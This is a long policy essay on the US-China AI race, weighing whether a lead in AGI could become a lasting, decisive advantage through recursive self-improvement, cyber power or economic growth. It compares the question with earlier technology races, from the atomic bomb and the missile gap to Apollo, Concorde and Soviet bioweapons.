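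Supporters of the controls can fairly say that the policy was meant to cause weaker chips and wasted engineering time. Critics reply that even if Washington reverses the controls, China will still know how to make its own chips and train models with fewer of them. Graylin concludes that the policy is "working narrowly while losing ground more broadly". The controls do seem to be working on frontier training, where the two-generation gap is real. It is harder to know how quickly China would have built up its chip industry without them, since it had wanted to rely less on foreign chips for years.

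Chinese developers also told Graylin that the chip shortage makes their models less safe, because companies with too few chips put training ahead of testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so. Graylin also found that most of them treat safety as compliance with government rules, so they might have used more chips to train larger models instead of testing.

The American rule of November 2026 on remote access to computing power targets the foreign data centres these companies rely on. If it works, it will widen the gap between American and Chinese models more than Huawei's weaker chips have so far, because Chinese developers have mostly been able to avoid training their best models on those chips. It would also give Moonshot and others a reason to switch to Huawei's chips sooner than planned.

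## Would the first to build AGI gain a lasting advantage?

A lead of a few months justifies large risks only if it lasts, or if its holder can use it to gain something lasting. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as having enough technology and other resources to take complete control of the world. By this standard, having the best model or the strongest army is not enough, and even the American nuclear monopoly of the 1940s fell short.

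An AI lead might become decisive in several ways. AI systems could improve their successors so quickly that nobody else catches up, or a country could use AI to disarm its enemies. Its economy could become larger than the rest of the world's combined. A company could also lock in the world's customers, as a few firms have done with search engines and operating systems.

Bostrom thought the answer depended most on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If this took only days or weeks, one project would probably finish before another had started. If it took decades, several projects could make the transition at the same time.

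### What happens to a four-month lead

Suppose two developers' AI systems both double in ability every four months, and one developer is four months behind the other. The follower always has what the leader had one doubling ago, so the leader is always twice as capable. More generally, if ability doubles every T months and the follower is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/T) times as capable. This ratio stays the same however long they compete. After ten years, both would be about a billion times as capable as when they began, and the leader would still be twice as capable as the follower.

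Each doubling could also take less time than the last. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) starts from a common model in which the rate of improvement depends on current ability raised to some power. A power of 1 gives the steady doubling above. With any higher power, ability reaches infinity on a definite date. If the power is 2, the leader's advantage is 1 + L/m, where m is the number of months left before that date. With a power below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

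The table shows how many times more capable the leader is than a follower four months behind, under three kinds of growth.

| Kind of growth | 12 months before the runaway date | 4 months before | 1 month before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowing (the same amount added each month, starting 20 months before that date) | 2 | 1.33 | 1.27 |
| Exponential (doubling every 4 months) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Runaway (a power of 2) | 1.33 | 2 | 5 |

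Much of the dispute about lasting dominance is therefore about the shape of growth. People who expect a permanent lead assume something like the bottom row, while those who compare AI with other competitive industries assume one of the other rows. The bottom row also starts with the smallest lead, so a close contest today is poor evidence that the contest will stay close.

Ord does not expect anything to reach infinity. He calls the time it takes to design and train each new system the generation time. If that time has a minimum, growth can't reach infinity by any date, however large each improvement is.

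When growth is faster than exponential, the relative gap between the leader and a follower widens. Suppose each generation of AI has the ability of the previous one plus the square of that ability. Starting from 1, ability goes to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806. A rival one generation behind has half the leader's ability, then a third, then a seventh, then a forty-third. Ord thinks faster-than-exponential growth is much easier to achieve than growth that heads for infinity. He warns that self-improvement would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely because of this widening gap.

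Arbel and Tokson argue that a lasting lead would require exponential growth, and they doubt self-improvement can deliver it because technologies usually bring diminishing returns. The calculation suggests that even exponential growth would not be enough, since it preserves a lead without widening it. Being permanently twice as capable as a rival would be valuable, but far from sufficient to control the world.

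Even runaway growth would eventually slow as it reached physical limits. The follower would reach the same limits a few months later, unless the leader had used those months to stop it from catching up.

### Is AI research speeding itself up?

People disagree about what counts as recursive self-improvement. Some apply the term to any use of AI in building AI, which has been going on for years. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says full recursive self-improvement requires a system that can build its own successor. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and seven other economists avoid the term and ask instead whether AI progress would keep accelerating if companies stopped adding researchers and chips.

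Their answer depends on a feedback loop in which better algorithms make AI systems more capable, more capable systems add to the research effort, and more research effort produces better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself if each trip around the loop brings a bigger proportional gain than the last, but if the gains shrink, it fades unless people keep adding resources.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They estimate that making algorithms 1% more efficient raises a model's score by about 0.065 points, and that 1% more research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points have to add at least 1% to research effort, so each full point has to make research about 15% more productive.

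The best available figure is lower. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI tools made engineers any faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them about four times as productive. That is a gain of roughly 9% per point. To reach the threshold over the same period, AI would have had to make them about ten times as productive.

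Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably exaggerated, which would put the true figure even further below the threshold. But the 9% is an average, and the recent gains may be larger. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Anthropic compared its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Mythos Preview did better than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for Anthropic's 2025 models.

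The threshold is uncertain too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 1% more research effort improves software by between 1.2% and 1.9%, instead of 1%. If these are comparable with Cunningham and colleagues' measure, the highest estimate would lower the threshold to about 8% a point, just below what AI is estimated to be achieving already. The calculation deserves little weight because changing this one input can reverse its result.

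Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, signed the paper by Chan and colleagues, as did Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The signatories think productivity gains have not reached the point of triggering an explosion but are "likely approaching that threshold". They base this on Cunningham and colleagues, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other.

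Chan and colleagues also estimate that once AI systems match expert researchers at today's running costs, a single frontier developer would have enough computing power to run the equivalent of millions of them. Frontier companies now employ thousands. In the same estimate, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months of full automation if the returns to research stayed within the cited range and nothing else got in the way.

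Several things could get in the way:

- Good ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, and today's agents seem to reach mainly the low-hanging fruit.
- Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, software progress alone probably can't produce an explosion.
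- AI may be unable to do some parts of research, which would then hold up the rest.
- Training a frontier model can take three months or more, so a developer may have to wait however clever its automated researchers are. This is Ord's generation time in practice.

Chan and colleagues think the evidence on most of these is mixed or indirect. Two economists from the paper Cunningham co-wrote took a similar view in a note published by METR (2026), which measures AI capabilities. They wrote that they did not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

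Anthropic reports that the share of its AI research and development that Claude completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. But it has not reported a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress. Handing a quarter of the work to Claude can leave that pace much the same if the rest takes as long as before.

On balance, the evidence from 2026 fits exponential growth better than runaway growth, though there is a real chance that this will change in the next few years. Premise 3 requires runaway growth or something equally powerful, so the evidence falls well short of supporting it, but the chance of a change is too large for a government to ignore. According to Clark (2026) in *Import AI 473*, RAND has recommended that the United States spend money now to keep its options open because so much about the next phase is unknown.

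### Could better AI disarm a nuclear power?

China has nuclear weapons that could reach American cities, so a decisive advantage over China would require a way to destroy those weapons before launch or stop them in flight. The political scientist James Fearon considers both in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) and thinks AGI would provide neither.

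An attacker would have to destroy nearly every missile, submarine and bomber at once, using a plan it could never test under real conditions. The defender could add decoys, move its weapons at random, find other ways to deliver them, or disconnect their controls from outside networks. Even a country with a vastly larger economy and better conventional forces could not safely invade. Arbel and Tokson add that many of China's nuclear systems are not networked, which limits the damage a cyberattack could do.

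Fearon's argument holds only if the defender can find countermeasures. A superintelligent attacker might find weaknesses that no human planner has considered, and a rival months behind might not recognise the danger. But the attacker would also need a great deal of equipment. A nearly perfect missile defence requires sensors and interceptors, and a four-month lead in software leaves little time to manufacture them. Chan and colleagues themselves note that physical experiments and supply chains might keep even superhuman AI from greatly speeding up technological progress in general.

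Cyber operations need much less equipment, and Chan and colleagues cite them as an area where a modest lead could become decisive. A country that could break into its rival's power grids, banks and AI laboratories at will would have enormous leverage. It might even slow the rival's AI research and so extend its own lead. The rival could still retaliate with nuclear weapons, however, so the advantage would be decisive in cyberspace but not in Bostrom's sense.

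### How followers catch up

The growth calculation treats the lag as fixed, but a follower can shorten it by learning from the leader. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which worked through a problem at length before answering. Researchers had long suspected that this would help, but nobody had shown that it worked so well at scale. OpenAI said little about its methods, but four months later DeepSeek released R1, having mastered the same approach.

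Arbel and Tokson think that competitors most needed proof that the approach worked, and that the release itself gave them this proof. Competitors could then concentrate on a goal they knew was reachable. If so, even a very secretive leader helps its followers whenever it shows the public what its systems can do.

Followers can also use distillation, which doesn't require access to the stronger model's parameters. Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax) of distilling its models through more than 16 million exchanges on roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account, no more than a busy programmer might make, which helps explain why companies find distillation hard to stop.

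DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly called itself ChatGPT and reproduced GPT-4's jokes. This suggests that DeepSeek trained it on OpenAI's outputs, although V3 could also have learned this behavior from the large amount of ChatGPT-written text on the internet.

Much of the copying is open and legal, and it goes in both directions. Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. DeepSeek built smaller versions of R1 on Meta's open-weight Llama models. Meta then reportedly set up war rooms to work out how DeepSeek had made R1.

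Espionage could shorten the lag most, because someone who steals a finished model gets all its abilities at once. Arbel and Tokson consider AI companies easier to breach than the government sites that hold nuclear secrets, and they report at least one breach of a major company's systems. In the runaway example, a theft that cut the lag from four months to two weeks would reduce the leader's advantage one month before the runaway date from a factor of 5 to a factor of 1.5.

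Leads in some other technologies have lasted much longer. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, sells EUV machines for making chips, and the United States flew stealth aircraft decades before China did. Arbel and Tokson explain that these leads depend on industrial capacity, huge investments and tacit knowledge. People acquire tacit knowledge by doing the work and have trouble writing it down, so someone who steals the plans for a stealth fighter still has to learn how to build one.

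AI depends on ideas, which are easy to copy, and on chips, which are very hard to copy. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms have so far helped the largest training runs most. A Chinese laboratory with less computing power would therefore gain less from learning an American method. A shortage of computing power might prevent an intelligence explosion, but it would also make America's lead in chips more valuable.

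The leader could also keep its best model to itself. Developers already tend to use new systems internally first, and rivals can't distill a model without access to it. Rivals have caught up quickly in a period when companies published or sold most of what they made, so that record may overstate how well a follower would keep up with a more secretive leader. But a company that doesn't sell its best model loses revenue that could pay for more chips.

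Premise 4 is that going faster keeps the United States ahead. In the exponential example, suppose both sides' doubling time falls from four months to three while the lag stays at four months. The leader's advantage rises from 2 to about 2.5. Adding two months to the lag instead, perhaps through better security, would raise it to about 2.8 with no change in speed. Speeding up might also change the lag, since Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader who accelerates often pulls its competitors along. Speed helps a country stay ahead, but it is only one way to do so, and a poor one when the lead is easy to copy.

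### Customers and economic growth

A market can have a lasting winner even when rivals fully understand the technology. The usual reason is network effects, which make a product more useful to each person as more people use it. A messaging app is worthless if nobody else has it. A chatbot writes letters just as well whether or not the user's friends have it, so its customers can leave more easily.

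Arbel and Tokson point out that AI companies regularly trade places at the top of the rankings and that many customers care more about cost, speed or reliability than having the smartest model. Some commentators already see models as commodities. A senior Google engineer titled an internal memo "We Have no Moat, and Neither Does OpenAI". Prices have also fallen rapidly, though unevenly across tasks, according to a 2025 analysis that Chan and colleagues cite.

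Companies may yet find ways to keep their customers. An assistant that knows a firm's procedures and has access to its files is harder to replace than a website that answers questions. A successful developer can also spend its revenue on more chips, build a better model and attract more customers. Cunningham and colleagues say this loop already operates for individual companies. But investors still fund most of the spending at AI laboratories, so a developer with fewer customers can keep competing if it has patient investors or government backing.

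Winning customers would also bring a country only part of the benefit of AI. Cunningham and colleagues cite research in which people said how much they would have to be paid to give up AI chatbots for a while. The answers implied that users gain substantially more from chatbots than the companies selling them earn. A country can therefore get much of the benefit of AI even if it buys the technology from abroad.

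In principle, a country could become dominant through growth alone. If a country with a quarter of world output grew by 25% a year while everyone else grew by 3%, it would produce about 70% of world output after ten years. It could then afford more soldiers, ships and computing power than all its rivals combined.

Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. They may be underestimating AI's effects, but rapid progress in AI research would not necessarily spread to the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues think AI could accelerate in "narrow" fields such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can quickly check the answer, long before it does so in construction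 or medicine.

### Does power come from inventing AI or from using it?

In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that general-purpose technologies such as electricity take decades to spread and most benefit the country that uses them in the most industries. He therefore thinks that concern about who invents a technology is usually misplaced. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in chemicals, but the United States overtook its rivals economically. Ding's explanation is that America was better at putting machinery to work across its economy, partly because it trained large numbers of ordinary engineers.

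If Ding is right, a four-month lead in frontier models matters much less than how many hospitals, factories and offices can use them well. A government would then do better to train people and help small firms adopt AI than to race to AGI. China would not necessarily have the advantage, despite its many adoption targets. Ding has also argued that China has been worse at spreading new technologies than at producing them, and AI Plus may be partly an attempt to correct that.

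His historical evidence is limited because there have been only a few industrial revolutions, and the countries that took the lead also had other advantages. The United States had a larger population and home market than Germany, for example, so it is hard to tell how much its engineers contributed to its lead.

Ding's theory also explains little about uses of AI that do not have to spread through the economy to matter. A military cyber unit needs a few hundred people and a very good model. It would be just as dangerous if the rest of the country's economy were years behind in using AI.

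AGI might also spread faster than electricity did. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because people had to redesign the buildings and learn new ways of working. A system that could do most intellectual work could plan much of the redesign itself, and companies can get software over the internet. The survey of executives suggests that firms are still slow to benefit from AI, but today's AI cannot manage the changeover for them.

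In 2026, AI progress was rapid but fairly steady, and rivals were a few months apart. Under those conditions, Ding's theory is a better guide to national power than premise 3. But the changes he studied took decades, so they offer little guidance for a period in which one developer might make several years' progress in a few months.

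## What happened in earlier technology races?

Governments have run technology races before, and historians can now compare what each side feared with what the other was doing. In the essay *Are you really in a race?* (2022), Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, looks mainly at the atomic bomb and the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. Belfield argues that in both cases brilliant, well-meaning people sped up a dangerous technology to beat a rival who wasn't trying to win.

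The case for racing to AGI depends on whether the rival is also racing, whether there is a finish line, and whether the first country to reach it stays ahead. It also matters whether governments stop racing once their original reason is gone. Earlier technology races offer mixed evidence on all four questions, including one case in which the most suspicious observers were right.

### The atomic bomb

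Fear of a German bomb was reasonable when it began. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, and by the following spring the German war office had a secret nuclear project. In August 1939 Leo Szilárd, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Berlin when Hitler came to power, persuaded Albert Einstein to sign a letter warning President Roosevelt.

The United States still took three years to start in earnest. Ord (2022) recounts in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a badly run committee held up the work, and that its head filed away a crucial British report without showing it to his scientists. Roosevelt approved a serious effort in October 1941, and the Manhattan Project formally began in August 1942. It cost about $2 billion and employed some 125,000 people at its peak.

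Meanwhile, Germany was deciding not to try to build an atomic bomb. In December 1941, with the invasion of the Soviet Union going badly, German research offices received orders to drop work that could not help in the current war. The army handed its uranium programme back to a civilian research council. By June 1942 Albert Speer, the armaments minister, had concluded that a bomb was out of reach, and he started the V-2 rocket programme instead.

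*How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026) goes further and argues that a German bomb project never started. The uranium programme cost about 10 million marks. Popp and colleagues estimate that 2 billion marks would have strained the German economy about as much as the Manhattan Project's $2 billion strained the American one, so the German effort was roughly one two-hundredth the size. The army's main report on the programme, from February 1942, contained no new work on how a bomb would explode. Mark Walker, the leading historian of the subject, thinks that whether Germany tried to build a bomb depends on what one means by "try", because the scientists did what they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply with him about the scientists, but both sides accept that the German state never made the industrial effort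 a bomb required.

American fears of a German atomic bomb peaked in mid-1942, just as Germany was giving up on building one. Arthur Compton, who led the physicists in Chicago, warned that June that German bombs could fall on the United States in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German programme, but assumed that German physicists knew whatever the Americans knew, and the Americans had just become convinced that a bomb was feasible.

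By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy at a German scientific publisher, had concluded that the German atomic programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not rule it out while any doubt remained. That November, American investigators following the army through Europe found laboratories and documents that showed Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one.

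German journals also contained useful evidence. Popp and colleagues count some 500 wartime articles on nuclear physics and cosmic rays, many by people a bomb project would almost certainly have needed. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist in the British programme, read several years of these journals and found no sign of a crash effort. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the Los Alamos laboratory, came across a revealing German paper on uranium in March 1944, but warned that it might be a deception. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, and correctly guessed that the United States was secretly working on a bomb.

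German physicists also worried increasingly about an American bomb, none more than Werner Heisenberg, the German programme's leading scientist, according to the historian Serhii Plokhy in *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. Germany did not build a bomb, so fear of a rival's was evidently not enough to make a country build its own.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, was the only scientist to resign because Germany had no bomb. In *Rotblat Account*, taken from his 1985 article, he writes that "the whole purpose" of his being there had disappeared. Groves had already shaken him in March 1944 by remarking over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Some of the colleagues who stayed wanted to see whether their calculations were right, some hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat thought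 most scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

The security chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing Rotblat of spying. The chief conceded that it was worthless but insisted that Rotblat keep his reasons for leaving to himself. Rotblat told people he was worried about his wife in Poland and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. Seven months later the United States tested a bomb, and in August 1945 it dropped two on Japan, which had no serious nuclear programme.

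The test gave this race a clear finish line, but the American monopoly lasted only four years. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb on 29 August 1949, helped greatly by spies inside the Manhattan Project. American analysts had expected the Soviets to need about a decade. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable one in 1955.

### The bomber and missile gaps

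At an air display in 1955, the Soviet air force apparently flew the same ten heavy bombers past the reviewing stand in different formations. The CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma* explains that observers thought they had seen at least 20 and reasoned that the whole fleet could number up to 40. American analysts later overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union was building the bombers.

According to *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, which the president's son wrote as a White House aide, American intelligence predicted in 1957 that the Soviet Union would have 250 to 450 heavy bombers and tankers by 1959. A year later, it cut the forecast to 100 to 150. Belfield reports that the Soviets had only 30 of their new M-4 bombers in 1956 and never built more than 93, while the American bomber fleet grew to over 2,500.

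This false alarm did less damage than it might have. In July 1956, American U-2 spy planes photographed nine Soviet bomber bases, and the pictures showed none of the new bombers. The White House was then able to turn down Air Force requests for more B-52s. But it had to keep the photographs secret, so the public argument continued.

The missile gap lasted longer. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and that October launched Sputnik, the source of the phrase "Sputnik moment" that politicians used after DeepSeek released R1. According to *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a CIA history by Bird and Bird, Washington responded by starting or accelerating about a dozen strategic weapons programmes at once. Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled official predictions of several hundred Soviet ICBMs by 1960 or 1961,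 and thousands later in the decade. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged such fears by boasting that his factories made missiles "like sausages".

In September 1961, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets had 10 to 25 launchers, according to the State Department's declassified *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). Ellsberg remembered the figure as exactly four, against about 40 American missiles. The estimate doesn't give the figure of four, but it allows that the Soviets might have been able to fire only a token salvo. The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put the number at about 50, partly because he thought a country with such an aggressive foreign policy must have many missiles.

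The agencies also counted 250 to 300 Soviet launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe. The Soviet Union was building many missiles, but few that could hit the United States. According to the State Department document, Soviet leaders had probably decided in about 1958 to wait for a smaller ICBM instead of deploying many of their cumbersome first model.

Bird and Bird call the earlier estimates "reasonable, although erroneous" and blame Soviet secrecy, deception and real successes as well as poor intelligence and biased analysis. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the estimates contributed to the crisis but did not cause it. The agency was judging its own work, but Soviet secrecy and boasting would have misled careful analysts too. The Air Force probably added to the error, since it stood to receive the new missiles and produced some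 of the highest estimates of how many the Soviets had.

Learning the truth didn't stop the build-up. The United States deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles by 1967. The Soviets also started building in earnest, and a later State Department document estimated that they would have 250 to 350 ICBM launchers by mid-1965. The race had no finish line, and the United States lost its early lead within about a decade. By 1972, when the two countries first agreed to limit ICBMs, the Soviet Union had more of them than the United States.

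Belfield thinks the scare brought ICBMs forward by around five years, but this is hard to establish. According to the same intelligence estimate that exposed the gap, Soviet leaders had wanted several hundred ICBMs all along. Some of the Soviet build-up would therefore probably have happened anyway.

Correcting the mistake also carried risks. In October 1961 Roswell Gilpatric, an American official, made clear in a speech that Washington knew how weak the Soviet force was. Belfield suggests that this humiliated Khrushchev and contributed to the Cuban Missile Crisis a year later. Nine days after the speech, the Soviet Union tested the largest bomb in history. Belfield describes the test as a response to the speech, but Khrushchev had announced the test several days before Gilpatric spoke.

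### The race to the Moon

President Kennedy deliberately gave the Moon race a finish line. In May 1961, weeks after the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the end of the decade.

The Soviet Union was well ahead in space when Kennedy gave his speech, but it did not formally decide to send people to the Moon until more than three years later, in August 1964, perhaps partly because of the speech. Its effort was short of money and divided between competing designers. The giant N1 rocket it depended on failed in all four test flights between 1969 and 1972. For years, Soviet officials falsely denied that they had ever been in the race.

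Apollo cost about $25 billion at the time, and NASA's share of federal spending rose above 4% in 1966. Belfield says Apollo and the Manhattan Project each took about 0.4% of American GDP in their peak years. Ord puts the Manhattan Project's peak at about 0.05% of GDP, but his own figure of $1.8 billion over three years fits Belfield's estimate better.

Kennedy had doubts about the race. In 1962 he privately told the head of NASA that he was "not that interested in space" and cared mainly about beating the Soviets. In a speech to the United Nations in September 1963, he asked why the first flight to the Moon should be a matter of national competition and proposed a joint expedition. The Soviet government did not publicly take up the offer. Kennedy died two months later, and Congress barred NASA from paying for a joint landing without congressional consent.

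Americans first landed on the Moon in July 1969, and twelve had walked on it by December 1972. NASA cancelled the last three planned landings, and the Soviet Union abandoned its own programme in the mid-1970s. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, so the American victory has lasted, but its value has mostly been prestige. Apollo helped the American electronics industry but gave the United States no power to keep anyone else out of space. In 1975 American and Soviet spacecraft docked in orbit on a joint mission.

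The AI Action Plan invokes the space race as a model. That race is reassuring in one respect, because it ended when somebody won. But a Moon landing is easy to recognise, and it didn't help anybody reach another planet, whereas defenders of racing expect AGI to be useful for almost everything afterwards.

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The United States has already had one AI race with an Asian rival. In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build computers that could reason, understand speech and translate between languages. The ministry spent over 50 billion yen on it, or roughly $400 million. Japanese companies had recently taken much of the market for cars and memory chips from American ones, so many Americans took the plan seriously. In 1983 the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela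 McCorduck published a book warning that Japan could dominate computing.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, used the Japanese threat to help win support for its Strategic Computing Initiative, which began that year and spent about $1 billion over a decade. DARPA promised a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle for the Army, an automated assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy manage battles. American computer companies set up a joint research venture, and in 1984 Congress relaxed antitrust law to make such ventures easier. Britain started its own programme.

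None of these projects came close to its most ambitious goals. The Japanese researchers built machines that could carry out many logical steps at once, but by 1992 ordinary commercial computers had become so fast that few customers wanted specialised ones, and the ministry gave the software away. DARPA's vehicle could follow roads at low speed, but the Army never got the robot scout it had hoped for. In the late 1980s DARPA cut back its work on AI and put more of its money into faster computers.

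Japan really was competing, though it was openly trying to build up its computer industry, not to gain a military advantage. The goals were too vague to establish when a country had won. Both programmes also relied heavily on hand-written rules and logic, whereas the AI systems of the 2020s are based on neural networks, which learn from data. A country that won in the 1980s would have led the world in a method that other methods soon overtook.

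Some of the money was well spent. DARPA supported early work on parallel computing and on self-driving vans at Carnegie Mellon University, where a small neural network steered one of the vans in 1989. These results proved more useful than beating Japan would have been, and hardly anyone had promised them at the start.

The AI systems of the 1980s mostly failed outside demonstrations, while people now pay tens of billions of dollars a year for AI models, so the earlier failure doesn't mean today's AI will fizzle out too. It is a better warning against choosing a winner early. Chinese scientists who think AGI needs a body and American companies that think it needs more computing power can't both be right about the shortest path, and both may be wrong.

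### Supersonic airliners

Britain and France agreed in November 1962 to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound. The following June, Pan American announced that it had taken options on the aircraft, and Kennedy launched an American competitor the same week. The Soviet Union was developing its own supersonic airliner, the Tupolev Tu-144. This time all the rivals were really competing, and they agreed on what would count as reaching the goal.

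The Soviet Union flew the first supersonic airliner, the Tu-144, on the last day of 1968, two months before Concorde's first flight. The Tu-144 had serious technical problems and carried passengers for only seven months in the late 1970s. Concorde entered service in 1976. It was an engineering triumph, but it cost well over £1 billion to develop, against an original estimate of about £150 million. It also burned a great deal of fuel and was too loud to fly at supersonic speed over most countries. Only British Airways and Air France ever ran a regular service with their own Concordes, and they had 14 between them. British Airways made operating profits on Concorde for some years, but only because taxpayers had paid for its development.

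The British government had wanted to cancel the project as early as 1964, but the treaty with France had no exit clause. The United States could quit more easily, and in 1971 Congress stopped funding the American aircraft after the government had spent about $1 billion, despite warnings that the country would lose its leadership in aviation. Boeing went on to sell more than 1,500 of its slower 747s, which could carry far more people at a much lower price.

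Dropping out of this race did little harm because passengers turned out to value low fares more than speed. A country that gave up on AI altogether would be taking a much bigger risk, because AI has many more uses than a fast aeroplane. But the comparison is relevant to the choice between building the most capable model and building the one most people can afford. Chinese developers have concentrated on the latter.

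### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, promising not to develop or keep such weapons. It then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them for a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments began to learn the programme's scale only when a senior scientist defected in 1989. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

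Anyone who warned in 1972 that Moscow would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention was right. The convention had no inspections that could have caught the cheating, and the laboratories could pass for vaccine facilities. A country that relies only on a rival's signature can be wrong about the rival's compliance for 20 years.

The Soviets were also wrong about the Americans. Belfield writes that the Soviets cheated at least partly because they thought the United States was ahead in genetics and assumed that it would cheat too. But President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, and the United States had destroyed its stockpile. Soviet officials who suspected a secret American programme were in a race with no opponent, much as the Americans had been with missiles. By then a large military and industrial establishment depended on the work, and in Belfield's account that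 establishment helped to shape how Soviet leaders saw the threat.

The Soviet Union seems to have gained no lasting advantage from being so far ahead. A secret weapon cannot deter anyone, and no war came in which to use it. The United States came to no harm from not knowing, but it might have if there had been a war. An AGI programme would be harder to conceal, but a secret one would also be more dangerous in peacetime, because its owner could use the results for espionage, research or business without admitting where they came from.

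The table sets out how the four questions came out in each case.

| Race | Was the rival really running? | Was there a finish line? | Did first place last? | Did it continue after the premise failed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Germany: barely, and not after 1942 | Yes, a working bomb | Four years | Yes, the project carried on without a German rival |
| Bomber and missile gaps | Yes, but far more slowly than the United States feared | No | The American lead in ICBMs was gone by the early 1970s | Bombers: partly. Missiles: yes |
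| Moon landing | Yes, but from 1964 and with less money | Yes | Yes, mostly as prestige | It wound down soon after the landing |
| Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing | Yes, for mainly commercial aims | No, the goals were vague | Nobody reached them | For a few years, with different aims |
| Supersonic airliners | Yes | Yes, passenger service | No, the first to fly soon left service | Concorde: yes. The American project: no |
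| Soviet biological weapons | The United States had stopped, but the Soviet Union thought it had not | No | No visible advantage | Yes, for about 20 years |

### Belfield's warning

Belfield fears that people who work on AI safety and policy will make the same mistake as Szilárd and Ellsberg. They would come to believe in an "AGI gap", meaning that a dangerous opponent had a better than 10% chance of reaching AGI first. They would then support a sprint on the scale of the Manhattan Project, or about $84 billion a year by his 2022 estimate. If the opponent wasn't racing, the sprint would mainly bring forward a technology nobody yet knew how to control. He thought the most likely case was an American project motivated by fear of a Chinese one.

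A budget of the size he gave as a warning sign no longer shows that a government has decided to sprint. Four American companies have announced spending of $650 billion for 2026, nearly eight times as much.

Belfield's description of life at RAND may be the most uncomfortable part of his essay for people in AI. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks during his first summer there, believing he was helping to save the world. He and a young colleague didn't join RAND's generous pension scheme because neither expected to live long enough to collect. Belfield had heard people worried about AI say the same about their own pensions. The parallel shows that intelligence and dedication are poor evidence that the emergency is real. It doesn't show that the people worried about AI are wrong, since people in a real emergency would presumably behave much the same way.

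He first recommends being highly confident that a rival is sprinting before joining in. Governments and researchers could look for scientists who stop publishing, track large concentrations of computing power, follow public spending and use spies. The wartime record suggests that this can work. Peierls got a fairly accurate picture of the German programme from a library, and Flyorov got one of the American programme by noticing which publications were missing. By the same test, Chinese laboratories that still publish their methods and models don't look much like a Manhattan Project.

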